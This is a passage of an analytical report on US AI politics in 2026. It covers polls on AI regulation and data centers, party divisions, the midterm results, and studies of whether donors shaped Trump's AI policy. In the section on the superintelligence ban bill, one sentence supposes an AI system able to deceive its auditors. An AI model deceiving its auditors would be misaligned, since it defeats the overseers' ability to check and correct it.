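Trump does little better. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31% approved of how he was dealing with AI in a poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from September 24 to 28 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) puts disapproval at 67%. Trump's overall approval was at a record low that month, so some who disapproved were probably judging him more than his AI policy.

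### Polls on testing, and who paid for them

Support for rules is broader than fear of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. It also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

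The question included one drawback of regulation, a delay, but not the one Trump talks about most, falling behind China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that 69% of the same people thought it important to stay ahead of China. The pollsters did not ask them to choose between that lead and regulation.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and found that 68%, and 58% of Republicans, thought there was too little regulation of AI. Navigator Research, a progressive pollster, got a similar result in October. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

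Campaigners have published more striking figures, especially for Republicans:

- The Future of Life Institute released a poll on May 22, the day after Trump called off the testing order. Kahn reports that 79% of Republican voters in it favored government testing of models before release, and 87% favored a power to block models that threaten national security.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) polled 750 Republican voters on May 8–10. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 47% strongly and 30% somewhat supported a plan for government testing before release.
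- The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mandatory safety standards beat every alternative on offer.
- The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, reported 20-to-1 support for safety procedures in Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*.

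All four groups want more government oversight of AI, and none had much reason to publish a poll showing opposition to it. The wording of their questions can also favor their position. ARI told Republicans that "President Trump is considering" the testing plan, just after asking them to think about terrorists and hostile governments using AI. The mention of Trump and the earlier question probably both raised support.

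Even so, the 79% figure is believable, and Quinnipiac's independent poll provides a rough check on it. If Republicans are 30% of adults and made up all of the 9% who opposed independent standards, then 30% of Republicans were opposed. The true share must be lower, because some Democrats and independents surely opposed them too. Independent standards are not quite the same as government testing, but the two results are compatible.

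In ARI's survey, 71% of Republicans preferred mandatory AI testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing before release, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Trump's June order and September accord are both voluntary.

### Where voters rank AI

Voters can support a policy without basing their vote on it. In March, 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, but more were concerned about inflation (86%), healthcare (81%) and gun violence (69%) (Fox News, 2026). In September, 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), but they would not necessarily all switch parties to vote for one.

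Neither party had much of an advantage on AI before the election. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Democrats led 51–46 in an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters (Fox News, 2026), but those shares leave at most about 3% who trusted neither party.

An issue that ranks low with voters can rise quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. On this view, an AI disaster could turn a minor issue into a major one within weeks. This prediction is plausible but untested, because no such disaster has happened.

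### Data centers are a different issue

Quinnipiac found that 72% of adults would oppose a new data center in their community, up from 65% in March. Most of the opposition seems to come from concern about electricity bills and neighborhoods rather than fear of AI.

The best evidence comes from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), which tracked local votes on data centers and compiled dozens of polls. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Fear of extinction doesn't explain this difference, because that risk would be the same wherever a data center was built.

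In an October 29 survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling firm TrueDot, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, ahead of AI harms and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that environmental concern about AI rose from 41% to 53% in a year, mostly among Democrats.

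Voters who identify with Trump's MAGA movement support AI development more than they support data centers near their homes. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which 55% of these voters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of home, and 40% would oppose it.

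The two causes overlap in practice. A town that blocks a data center makes computing power a little scarcer, which suits people who want AI to slow down. But a developer can often build somewhere else, and campaigning against data centers does not commit a candidate to any position on testing frontier models.

The parties differ on all of this, but by less than they do on most political questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) has the sharpest question on risk:

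| Poll | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September 18–21 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| Labow, AP-NORC poll, September 24–28 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | Not given | 54% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | There is too little regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Navigator Research, October | There should be more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% |
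| Lundry, CBS exit poll, November 3 | Opposed to a data center in their community | 87% | 78% | 62% |

Most Republicans want more regulation, but fewer than a third call the risks very serious. Many must therefore want it for other reasons, such as worry about jobs or children, or distrust of the companies.

### The split among Republicans

Republican politicians and activists criticize the AI industry for several different reasons. In May more than 60 people affiliated with Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed the letter asking him to require government review of the most powerful models. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes their fear that "unelected elites" could control the technology. Humans First, a conservative group that opposes replacing people with machines, organized the letter. Kahn adds that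 many religious Christians see AI as a kind of false god.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone furthest on frontier models, with his bill to require reviews under the Energy Department. In the spring, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released her own proposal for a federal AI law. The Future of Life Institute praised it for winning support from groups across the political spectrum (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

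Republican governors' fights over AI have mostly concerned state power and local costs. Seventeen opposed the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The Senate later removed the measure by a vote of 99 to 1. Fortune (2026) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida backed a state bill to protect consumers from higher electricity prices caused by data centers.

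The other side includes David Sacks, Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and the Republicans in Congress who want federal law to override the states' AI rules. They argue that regulation would slow growth and help China. Both factions can claim to speak for the party's voters. Large majorities of Republicans support testing, as Bannon's side does, but MAGA supporters sided with the technology wing against a pause by two to one in the CNBC poll.

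Republican critics helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium, but Congress has not passed Hawley's bill or Blackburn's. Supporting compulsory testing is harder for a Republican legislator than for a poll respondent, because the legislator has to defy a president who has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules.

### Democrats and the bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason attacked the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

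The precursor list is central to the bill, but it is also a weakness. If the extinction argument is right, a ban that applied only once somebody had built superintelligence would come too late, so the law has to stop development earlier. But the earlier it does so, the more useful and fairly harmless software it will cover, and companies already sell AI with some of the abilities that would worry a cautious legislator.

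Supporters of a ban can answer that audits are little use against a system that can deceive its auditors. Opponents can reply that an American ban would not bind China.

Other Democrats have chosen regulation. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Scott Peters of California sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would let companies keep building frontier models under federal supervision. That conflicts with Sanders and Casar's pause on advanced development. Both camps agree that the government needs the legal power to stop a model. Trump has not asked Congress for that power.

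In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. AI building better AI is the second step in the usual argument that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction, so the narrower ban keeps the original purpose. It would still be hard to define, because AI already writes much of the code at leading AI companies.

### The November results

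On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, and all three winners had taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

Voters in ten states also decided 47 local measures on data centers. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Lundry found that this side did best when the ballot named a data center or a specific project. Measures that only changed a procedure, such as requiring a public vote on large developments, were much closer. Most of the measures were in places where people were already angry enough to force a vote, so the margins are weak evidence of national opinion.

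Some commentators saw the election as a national verdict. In *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, published in the left-wing Intercept, Mansoor (2026) wrote that voters had fought back against tech oligarchs. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the exit polls.

The exit polls are less clear. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers had mattered a great deal or decisively in their choice of a candidate for Congress, but more said the same of government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). In the AP's voter poll, about a quarter called AI data centers crucial.

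The figure was much lower in the TrueDot survey, where only 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an obvious interest in a low number. The question was also much stricter, since a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue.

Another TrueDot experiment helps explain why the results vary so much. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. The wording alone made a 24-point difference. People asked how much something mattered often give it some credit, so NBC's 56% probably overstates the share of votes that AI changed.

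CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but this doesn't show that the issue won votes. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center and voted Republican anyway, and Democratic voters were already more hostile to data centers. Climate Power, a campaign group, publicized an exit poll giving Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Voters can prefer a party's position on one issue without changing their vote because of it.

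Ohio has the strongest individual case. Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. In August, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had reportedly warned that data centers were an "anchor" around Husted's neck. That private warning came from people who wanted him to win, so it is better evidence than a victory speech. It still doesn't separate the effect of data centers from the effects of inflation and an unpopular president.

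Lundry concludes that the 2026 election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of the affordability problem people could see and vote against. This explanation fits the figures best. The data center issue probably helped Democrats in some close races, but there is hardly any evidence that fear of extinction did.

### The White House response

Before the election, Trump dismissed warnings that data centers would cost Republicans seats. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that he and the AI industry were sharing a political bet and that each could make the other more unpopular.

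PCAST, the president's science council, was due to meet on November 6, three days after the vote. Its members, who include Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Lisa Su of AMD, were going to advise Trump's new AI task force. An Energy Department spokesperson confirmed that the administration had canceled the meeting. The department's website briefly listed November 13 as the new date, but the department then withdrew that date by email, according to Sunil (2026), in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*. The White House did not respond to questions about why the meeting was canceled, according to 华尔街见闻's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting.

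Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, linked the cancellation to Democrats' sweeping victories. A photograph of the president's billionaire advisers would certainly have been badly timed. But technology shares had also fallen sharply the day before, and the meeting may have been cancelled for a more mundane reason.

Trump's other actions suggest that he still supported AI development. On the day of the canceled meeting he offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" from AI, and two weeks later he again opposed measures that would stifle development. The elections may have made him more careful about being seen with technology executives, but they did not persuade him to support mandatory safety rules.

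### What Democrats plan for 2027

Congressional plans have changed much more. Sunil reports that Democrats intend to introduce bills to protect consumers from electricity costs linked to data centers, require independent testing of advanced AI, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. The testing and liability bills are relevant to catastrophic risk. None of the three would ban superintelligence, though Sanders has kept pressing for a ban. In early December he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

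Trump could veto any of these bills, and most would first need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will depend on Republicans such as Hawley. Testing is the most likely subject for a deal, because it has the most support among Republican voters and Hawley has already written a bill for it.

From January, Democrats will run the congressional committees, which can hold hearings and compel witnesses to appear without Trump's approval or any Republican votes. Casar said within days of the election that AI executives should testify under oath. Committee members could then ask them about safety tests that the September accord lets their companies keep private.

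## Whether donations change policy

Trump's AI rules are looser than most voters want and closer to what many of his donors asked for. This would be true whether their donations had changed his policy or they had given to a politician who already agreed with them. Political scientists have spent decades trying to tell these two explanations apart, mostly by studying Congress.

### What donors get from Congress

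*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the cleanest test of access, a field experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 House members from one party to request meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. None of them had cosponsored the bill. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones and chose one office in each group at random. CREDO told that office that the people asking for a meeting were local campaign donors, and told the other two that they were local constituents. Everyone who wanted to attend had given to campaigns, so only the label differed.

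| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The chief of staff or the member | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donor label had little effect on whether people got a meeting but a large effect on whom they met. The counts are small (eight offices compared with three in the second row), though a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

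The emails never said that the donors had given to the member in question, so offices may have been responding to gifts they hoped to receive. This matters for any argument about timing, because a politician can favor a donor before the money arrives.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about policy. Nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, the researchers argue that if ordinary donors get extra access this easily, very large donors must get far more. That is likely for an unknown investor but less clear for the head of Nvidia, whose calls a commerce secretary would take without a donation.

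In a later experiment, reported in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to city governments in five states and could not detect better treatment for donors. But the law requires cities to answer these requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom they meet.

Evidence that money changes votes is weaker still. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, reviewed earlier studies, only one in four of which supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. In the paper's own analysis, the link mostly disappeared after accounting for differences between legislators and between their constituents. The paper also found that campaign giving rises with income but had not grown as a share of the economy in over a century. It concluded that most giving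 is closer to a hobby for people who care about politics than to an investment.

Gifts to MAGA Inc. from donors with large AI interests come to about $42 million. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, more than 100 times as much, in one quarter after a single export decision. If donations reliably changed decisions like that one, we would expect companies to give far more, so the relatively small sum is evidence against the view that policy is for sale.

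Part of the answer may be that the older research covered capped donations to legislators, each of whom has one vote among hundreds. A super PAC can take $25 million from one couple, and a president can grant or refuse an export licence without anyone else's approval.

### Whose preferences become policy

In a broader study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each policy took effect within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and major interest groups. They found that the views of middle-income people had almost no effect once they accounted for the views of the other two groups.

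Newspapers summarized this as proof that America is an oligarchy, but critics soon found problems with the study. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the middle class and the affluent disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and that the affluent side won only 53% of those. Omar Bashir (2015) showed that Gilens and Page's statistical model explained little of the variation in outcomes and could understate the influence of the middle class, because the two groups' opinions are so similar. Gilens and Page replied that counting majorities ignores how strongly each group favors a policy.

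The study is less useful for AI policy than its fame suggests, because it did not measure donations, and households at the 90th percentile of income do not typically donate to MAGA Inc. Its finding about interest groups is more relevant, since a trade association can influence a rule through expertise and persistence without giving the president anything.

### Firms with ties to presidents

Research on the executive branch is closer to Trump's case. *All the President's Friends* (Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang, 2020) matched White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 with company data. Firms' share prices tended to rise after their executives met senior officials, and the firms later received more government contracts. When Trump won in 2016, companies with access to Barack Obama's White House did worse than similar companies without it. Investors evidently valued the access. But officials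 may have invited executives whose companies were already about to do well, which would produce some of the same pattern.

During Trump's first term, American importers could apply for exemptions from his tariffs on Chinese goods, and officials decided thousands of these requests. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas, found that companies that had given to Republicans were more likely to get an exemption, and companies that had given to Democrats were less likely. This is the most relevant result for AI policy, because the administration was the same and the officials had similar freedom to decide. But the result is a correlation, and a tariff exemption affects one importer, while a rule on testing frontier models affects an industry whose members disagree.

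### Regulatory capture in AI policy

Research on capture in AI policy is scarce and consists mostly of interviews and case studies. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences government. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the funding of academics, and nine the control of information. Campaign donations were not among the six channels mentioned most often. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none.

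The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes how large parts of it said they welcomed regulation but then fought a 2024 California safety bill that applied only to a very narrow class of advanced models. Even Anthropic first opposed the bill, then said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

David Sacks had accused Anthropic of the opposite kind of capture, through rules that are too strict. Because both kinds are possible, critics can allege capture whether a company opposes a rule or supports it, which makes the charge hard to refute. The accusation is useful only if critics name the rule and show which firms gained from its wording.

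Lobbying disclosures fit the interview findings better than the donation records do. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* reports that in the first nine months of 2025, Meta spent $19.8 million on lobbying, Amazon spent $14 million, and Google and its parent spent $10.4 million. Together they spent slightly more than the $42 million that AI donors gave MAGA Inc. in all of 2025. Their lobbying covered every subject they care about, including privacy and competition law. Anthropic, which made no large gifts to Trump's causes, spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

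### The Lever's argument

In September 2026, The Lever made the most specific claim that donors had bought an AI policy. According to Raw Story, The Lever summed up the end of Biden's reporting rule as "money in, regulations out". It emphasized the Brockmans' $25 million, which came less than three months before the government formally withdrew the rule.

| Date | Government and campaign | Gifts |
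|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs his AI order | |
| December 2023 | Trump promises at an Iowa rally to cancel it | |
| July 2024 | The Republican platform repeats the promise | |
| September 11, 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes the reporting rule | |
| January 14, 2025 | | Tools for Humanity, $5 million |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes the order | |
| February–March 2025 | | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $6 million according to MAGA Inc.'s filing; The Lever reports $9 million, all in March |
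| June 27, 2025 | | Elon Musk, $5 million |
| Early September 2025 | The regulatory agenda still lists the rule | |
| September 2025 | | Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million |
| December 2025 | The administration withdraws the rule | |

The Brockmans' gift could not have caused the repeal, because Trump promised the repeal 21 months before the gift and carried it out more than seven months before the gift. His stated reason was also unrelated to the reporting duty. At the rally, he linked the repeal to a ban on using AI "to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024).

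The revocation also put the reporting rule at immediate risk. Section 3(b) of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) directed two of Trump's senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the canceled orders, and to rescind or replace it as appropriate. Fortune (2025) reported that the replacement order, issued three days later, required a second review.

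The case that earlier donors influenced the repeal is slightly stronger. Andreessen and Horowitz dined with Trump in the summer of 2024, and Masnick writes that Trump rewrote part of his platform afterwards. But in the passages Masnick quotes, Andreessen says only that they "confirmed" the AI policy with Trump. Trump had promised the repeal about seven months earlier, so the dinner could not have led to the promise, though it might have changed its wording. Tools for Humanity gave its $5 million six days before the repeal, too late to have prompted a promise made in 2023.

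The Lever has a better argument about what happened next. Revoking the order did not take away Commerce's power to demand reports under the Defense Production Act, so the department could have finished the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows the rule still at the "Final Rule Stage" in early September 2025. Officials were keeping the list up to date, since the same agenda dropped two other Commerce rules on exports, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The reporting rule stayed on that agenda and disappeared only after the $25 million arrived.

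But abandoned rules often stay on the regulatory agenda, and donations aren't needed to explain the delay. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would scrap another Biden rule, on the worldwide export of AI chips, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Ten months later the paperwork was still unfinished. Commerce sent a final rule on the subject for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

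The three-month gap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a reporter could have found a recent donation whenever the administration withdrew the rule. Large AI donors gave to MAGA Inc. in January, February, March, June and September 2025, so almost any day between mid-January and early December fell within three months of a gift.

The timing fits several explanations. The Brockmans' money could have helped to kill a rule that some official still hoped to save. It could also have been a thank-you for the repeal or a payment toward a later favor. Trump's officials might also have dropped the rule partly to attract future gifts, just as the congressional offices may have been seeking gifts when they offered better meetings to strangers described as donors. There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations. The money could have helped to kill the rule only if someone in the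 administration was seriously considering finishing it in September 2025, and no such person has come to light. Commerce's internal messages from that autumn, which congressional committees could request, would do more to settle the matter than further comparison of dates.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is that Trump changes policy because donors pay him. If so, he should move toward donors after they give, large donors should prevail over small ones, and companies that give nothing should lose. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025) called the December 2025 order against state AI laws "an early return" on the industry's efforts to cultivate him. Another edition of Axios' *AI+ Government* also says such efforts paid off, but one of its examples, Google avoiding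 a full breakup, was a judge's decision in a case that Trump's first administration had brought.

If access to officials is what changes policy, policy should shift soon after donors meet with officials, more often in its details than in its direction. Donations would help only by securing those meetings, so a company that got meetings without donating should do about as well.

The shared-belief explanation is that Trump and his donors agree. If so, he should have held his positions before the gifts, and he should keep them even when a major donor changes sides.

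A president concerned about rivalry with China would probably put few limits on American developers and tight limits on what China can get. Trump was already stressing the race with China at his 2024 dinner with Andreessen and Horowitz.

The last explanation is that the economy depends on AI spending. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy but 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. The 92% figure overstates the boost, because the country imports much of the equipment, but any president would hesitate to interrupt that investment. If this explanation is right, Trump will protect investment regardless of who has donated, and will quickly drop measures that threaten it. AI leaders who wanted guardrails seem to have believed this. *AI leaders find message for Trump* (Crilly, 2026) reports that by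 mid-September their message for him was that his billions were in danger without guardrails. They evidently expected money to move him more than extinction would, though that is only their guess.

### How the explanations score

In the table, "good" means that the explanation would have predicted most of what happened, "partial" that it accounts for some of it, and "poor" that it would have predicted the opposite. These ratings are judgments, and a reasonable person could change several of them by one grade.

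| Case | Purchase | Access | Shared belief | Rivalry with China | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing order, May–June 2026 | Poor | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| June 2026 restrictions | Poor | Partial | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Accord, September 2026 | Poor | Good | Good | Partial | Partial |
| Chip exports, 2025–2026 | Partial | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Preemption, 2025–2026 | Partial | Good | Partial | Partial | Good |

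Access explains the testing order best, because Sacks's call delayed it and the industry got a shorter testing window. Trump's dislike of regulation explains why he canceled the signing, but not why he signed the order 12 days later.

The June restrictions are the hardest case to reconcile with the view that donations bought Trump's AI policy. OpenAI had to delay a launch even though its president and his wife had given $25 million. The administration treated Anthropic, which had given nothing comparable, more harshly, which gives that view some support, but a grudge would also explain it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute thought the administration's priority had become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", according to the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). A grudge does not explain OpenAI's delay, or why Commerce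 lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. When the first customers regained access, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place".

Security fears about China and Russia are a better explanation, since Commerce used them as its legal basis, though blocking users in every foreign country went much further than those fears required. Access to Trump had mixed results. Chief executives spoke with him at a G7 summit five days after the restrictions began, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), but Anthropic's models stayed off the market for almost two more weeks. An adviser to several leading developers told Politico that they were "walking on eggshells", and companies feared that lobbying too hard could lead to export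 controls on them, as The Next Web (2026) reported. This fear suggests that donations had not bought the policy.

Mark Zuckerberg's access affected the accord's wording, and Trump already preferred self-policing. Zuckerberg had also reportedly phoned the president about an earlier plan for an AI regulator. Constantin (2026) notes in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run either version then under discussion, so the call probably had little effect on the most important choice, between an industry body and a public one.

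Decisions on chip exports partly fit nearly every theory of what drives policy. Jensen Huang met with Trump just before favorable decisions. Nvidia paid for permission to sell in China, but it did so by giving the Treasury a share of its revenue, which was far larger than its known gifts. Trump's decision to allow sales is weak evidence that rivalry with China drove the policy, because officials cited that rivalry both to withhold chips and to sell them, arguing that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

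The strongest case that donations change policy is preemption, the overriding of state AI laws by the federal government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI but did not promise preemption, which conflicts with the party's usual defense of states' powers. Trump took up preemption in office, after large gifts from people who wanted it. The Brennan Center (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, also found that much of his AI Action Plan echoed industry lobbyists' talking points.

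Trump's White House then went further than some of those companies had publicly asked. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and former Google employee, proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and not retaliate against whistleblowers. A Utah House committee approved it unanimously. The White House intervened on February 12 and killed the bill, according to an April story in The Next Web (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had both welcomed a similar law in New York. Other donors, such as Andreessen, may have wanted the Utah bill stopped, but Trump's own dislike of regulation explains the intervention just as well.

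Access scores highest overall, but it also has the easiest test to pass, because somebody important has nearly always spoken to Trump shortly before he decides anything. Reporters also look for a phone call when he changes his mind and seldom when he doesn't, so failed attempts to persuade him are harder to count. Huang's talks before the November 2026 rule on rented chips were one such failure.

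### Where donors disagreed

The purchase theory makes its clearest predictions when donors want opposite things, because the larger gift should then win.

Donations did not change federal AI policy in September 2026. Musk, the largest donor in technology, backed Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development, while Zuckerberg and Huang, whose companies had made much smaller known gifts, played down the danger. Trump refused to slow down, so the side with the larger gifts lost. Musk's endorsement may have been halfhearted, however, since he was still racing to build frontier models himself.

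Donors also split over the testing order. OpenAI favored voluntary testing, and Sacks objected. He had given $400,000 and held a fundraiser that raised $12 million. Even if all of that money counts as his, his total was about half of the Brockmans' $25 million. He got a delay and perhaps a shorter window, while OpenAI got the order. That is roughly what we would expect if larger donations brought more influence, but Anthropic also wanted voluntary testing and got the same result without giving anything.

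Three donors to Trump's ballroom disagreed about chip exports. In the fall of 2025, some members of Congress wanted to restrict exports to China and give American customers priority. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that November that Amazon and Microsoft, which need huge numbers of chips for their data centers, supported the effort. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed it. The White House and Sacks had opposed such limits since September, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), and Trump allowed the H200 sales in December. None of the three companies disclosed how much it gave, so outsiders can't tell whether the biggest donor among them got the policy it wanted.

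The AI industry is also divided over open models, which anyone can download and change. Axios reported in 2026 that the leading labs were warning the government about misuse, while developers of open models stressed the need for competition. The two groups want different policies, so a donation from the industry cannot secure both.

State AI laws are the issue on which the donors come closest to agreeing. Here Trump gave them most of what a president can give alone: an executive order, a task force to sue states and a draft bill. They most wanted a federal statute, but a Republican Congress twice failed to pass one.
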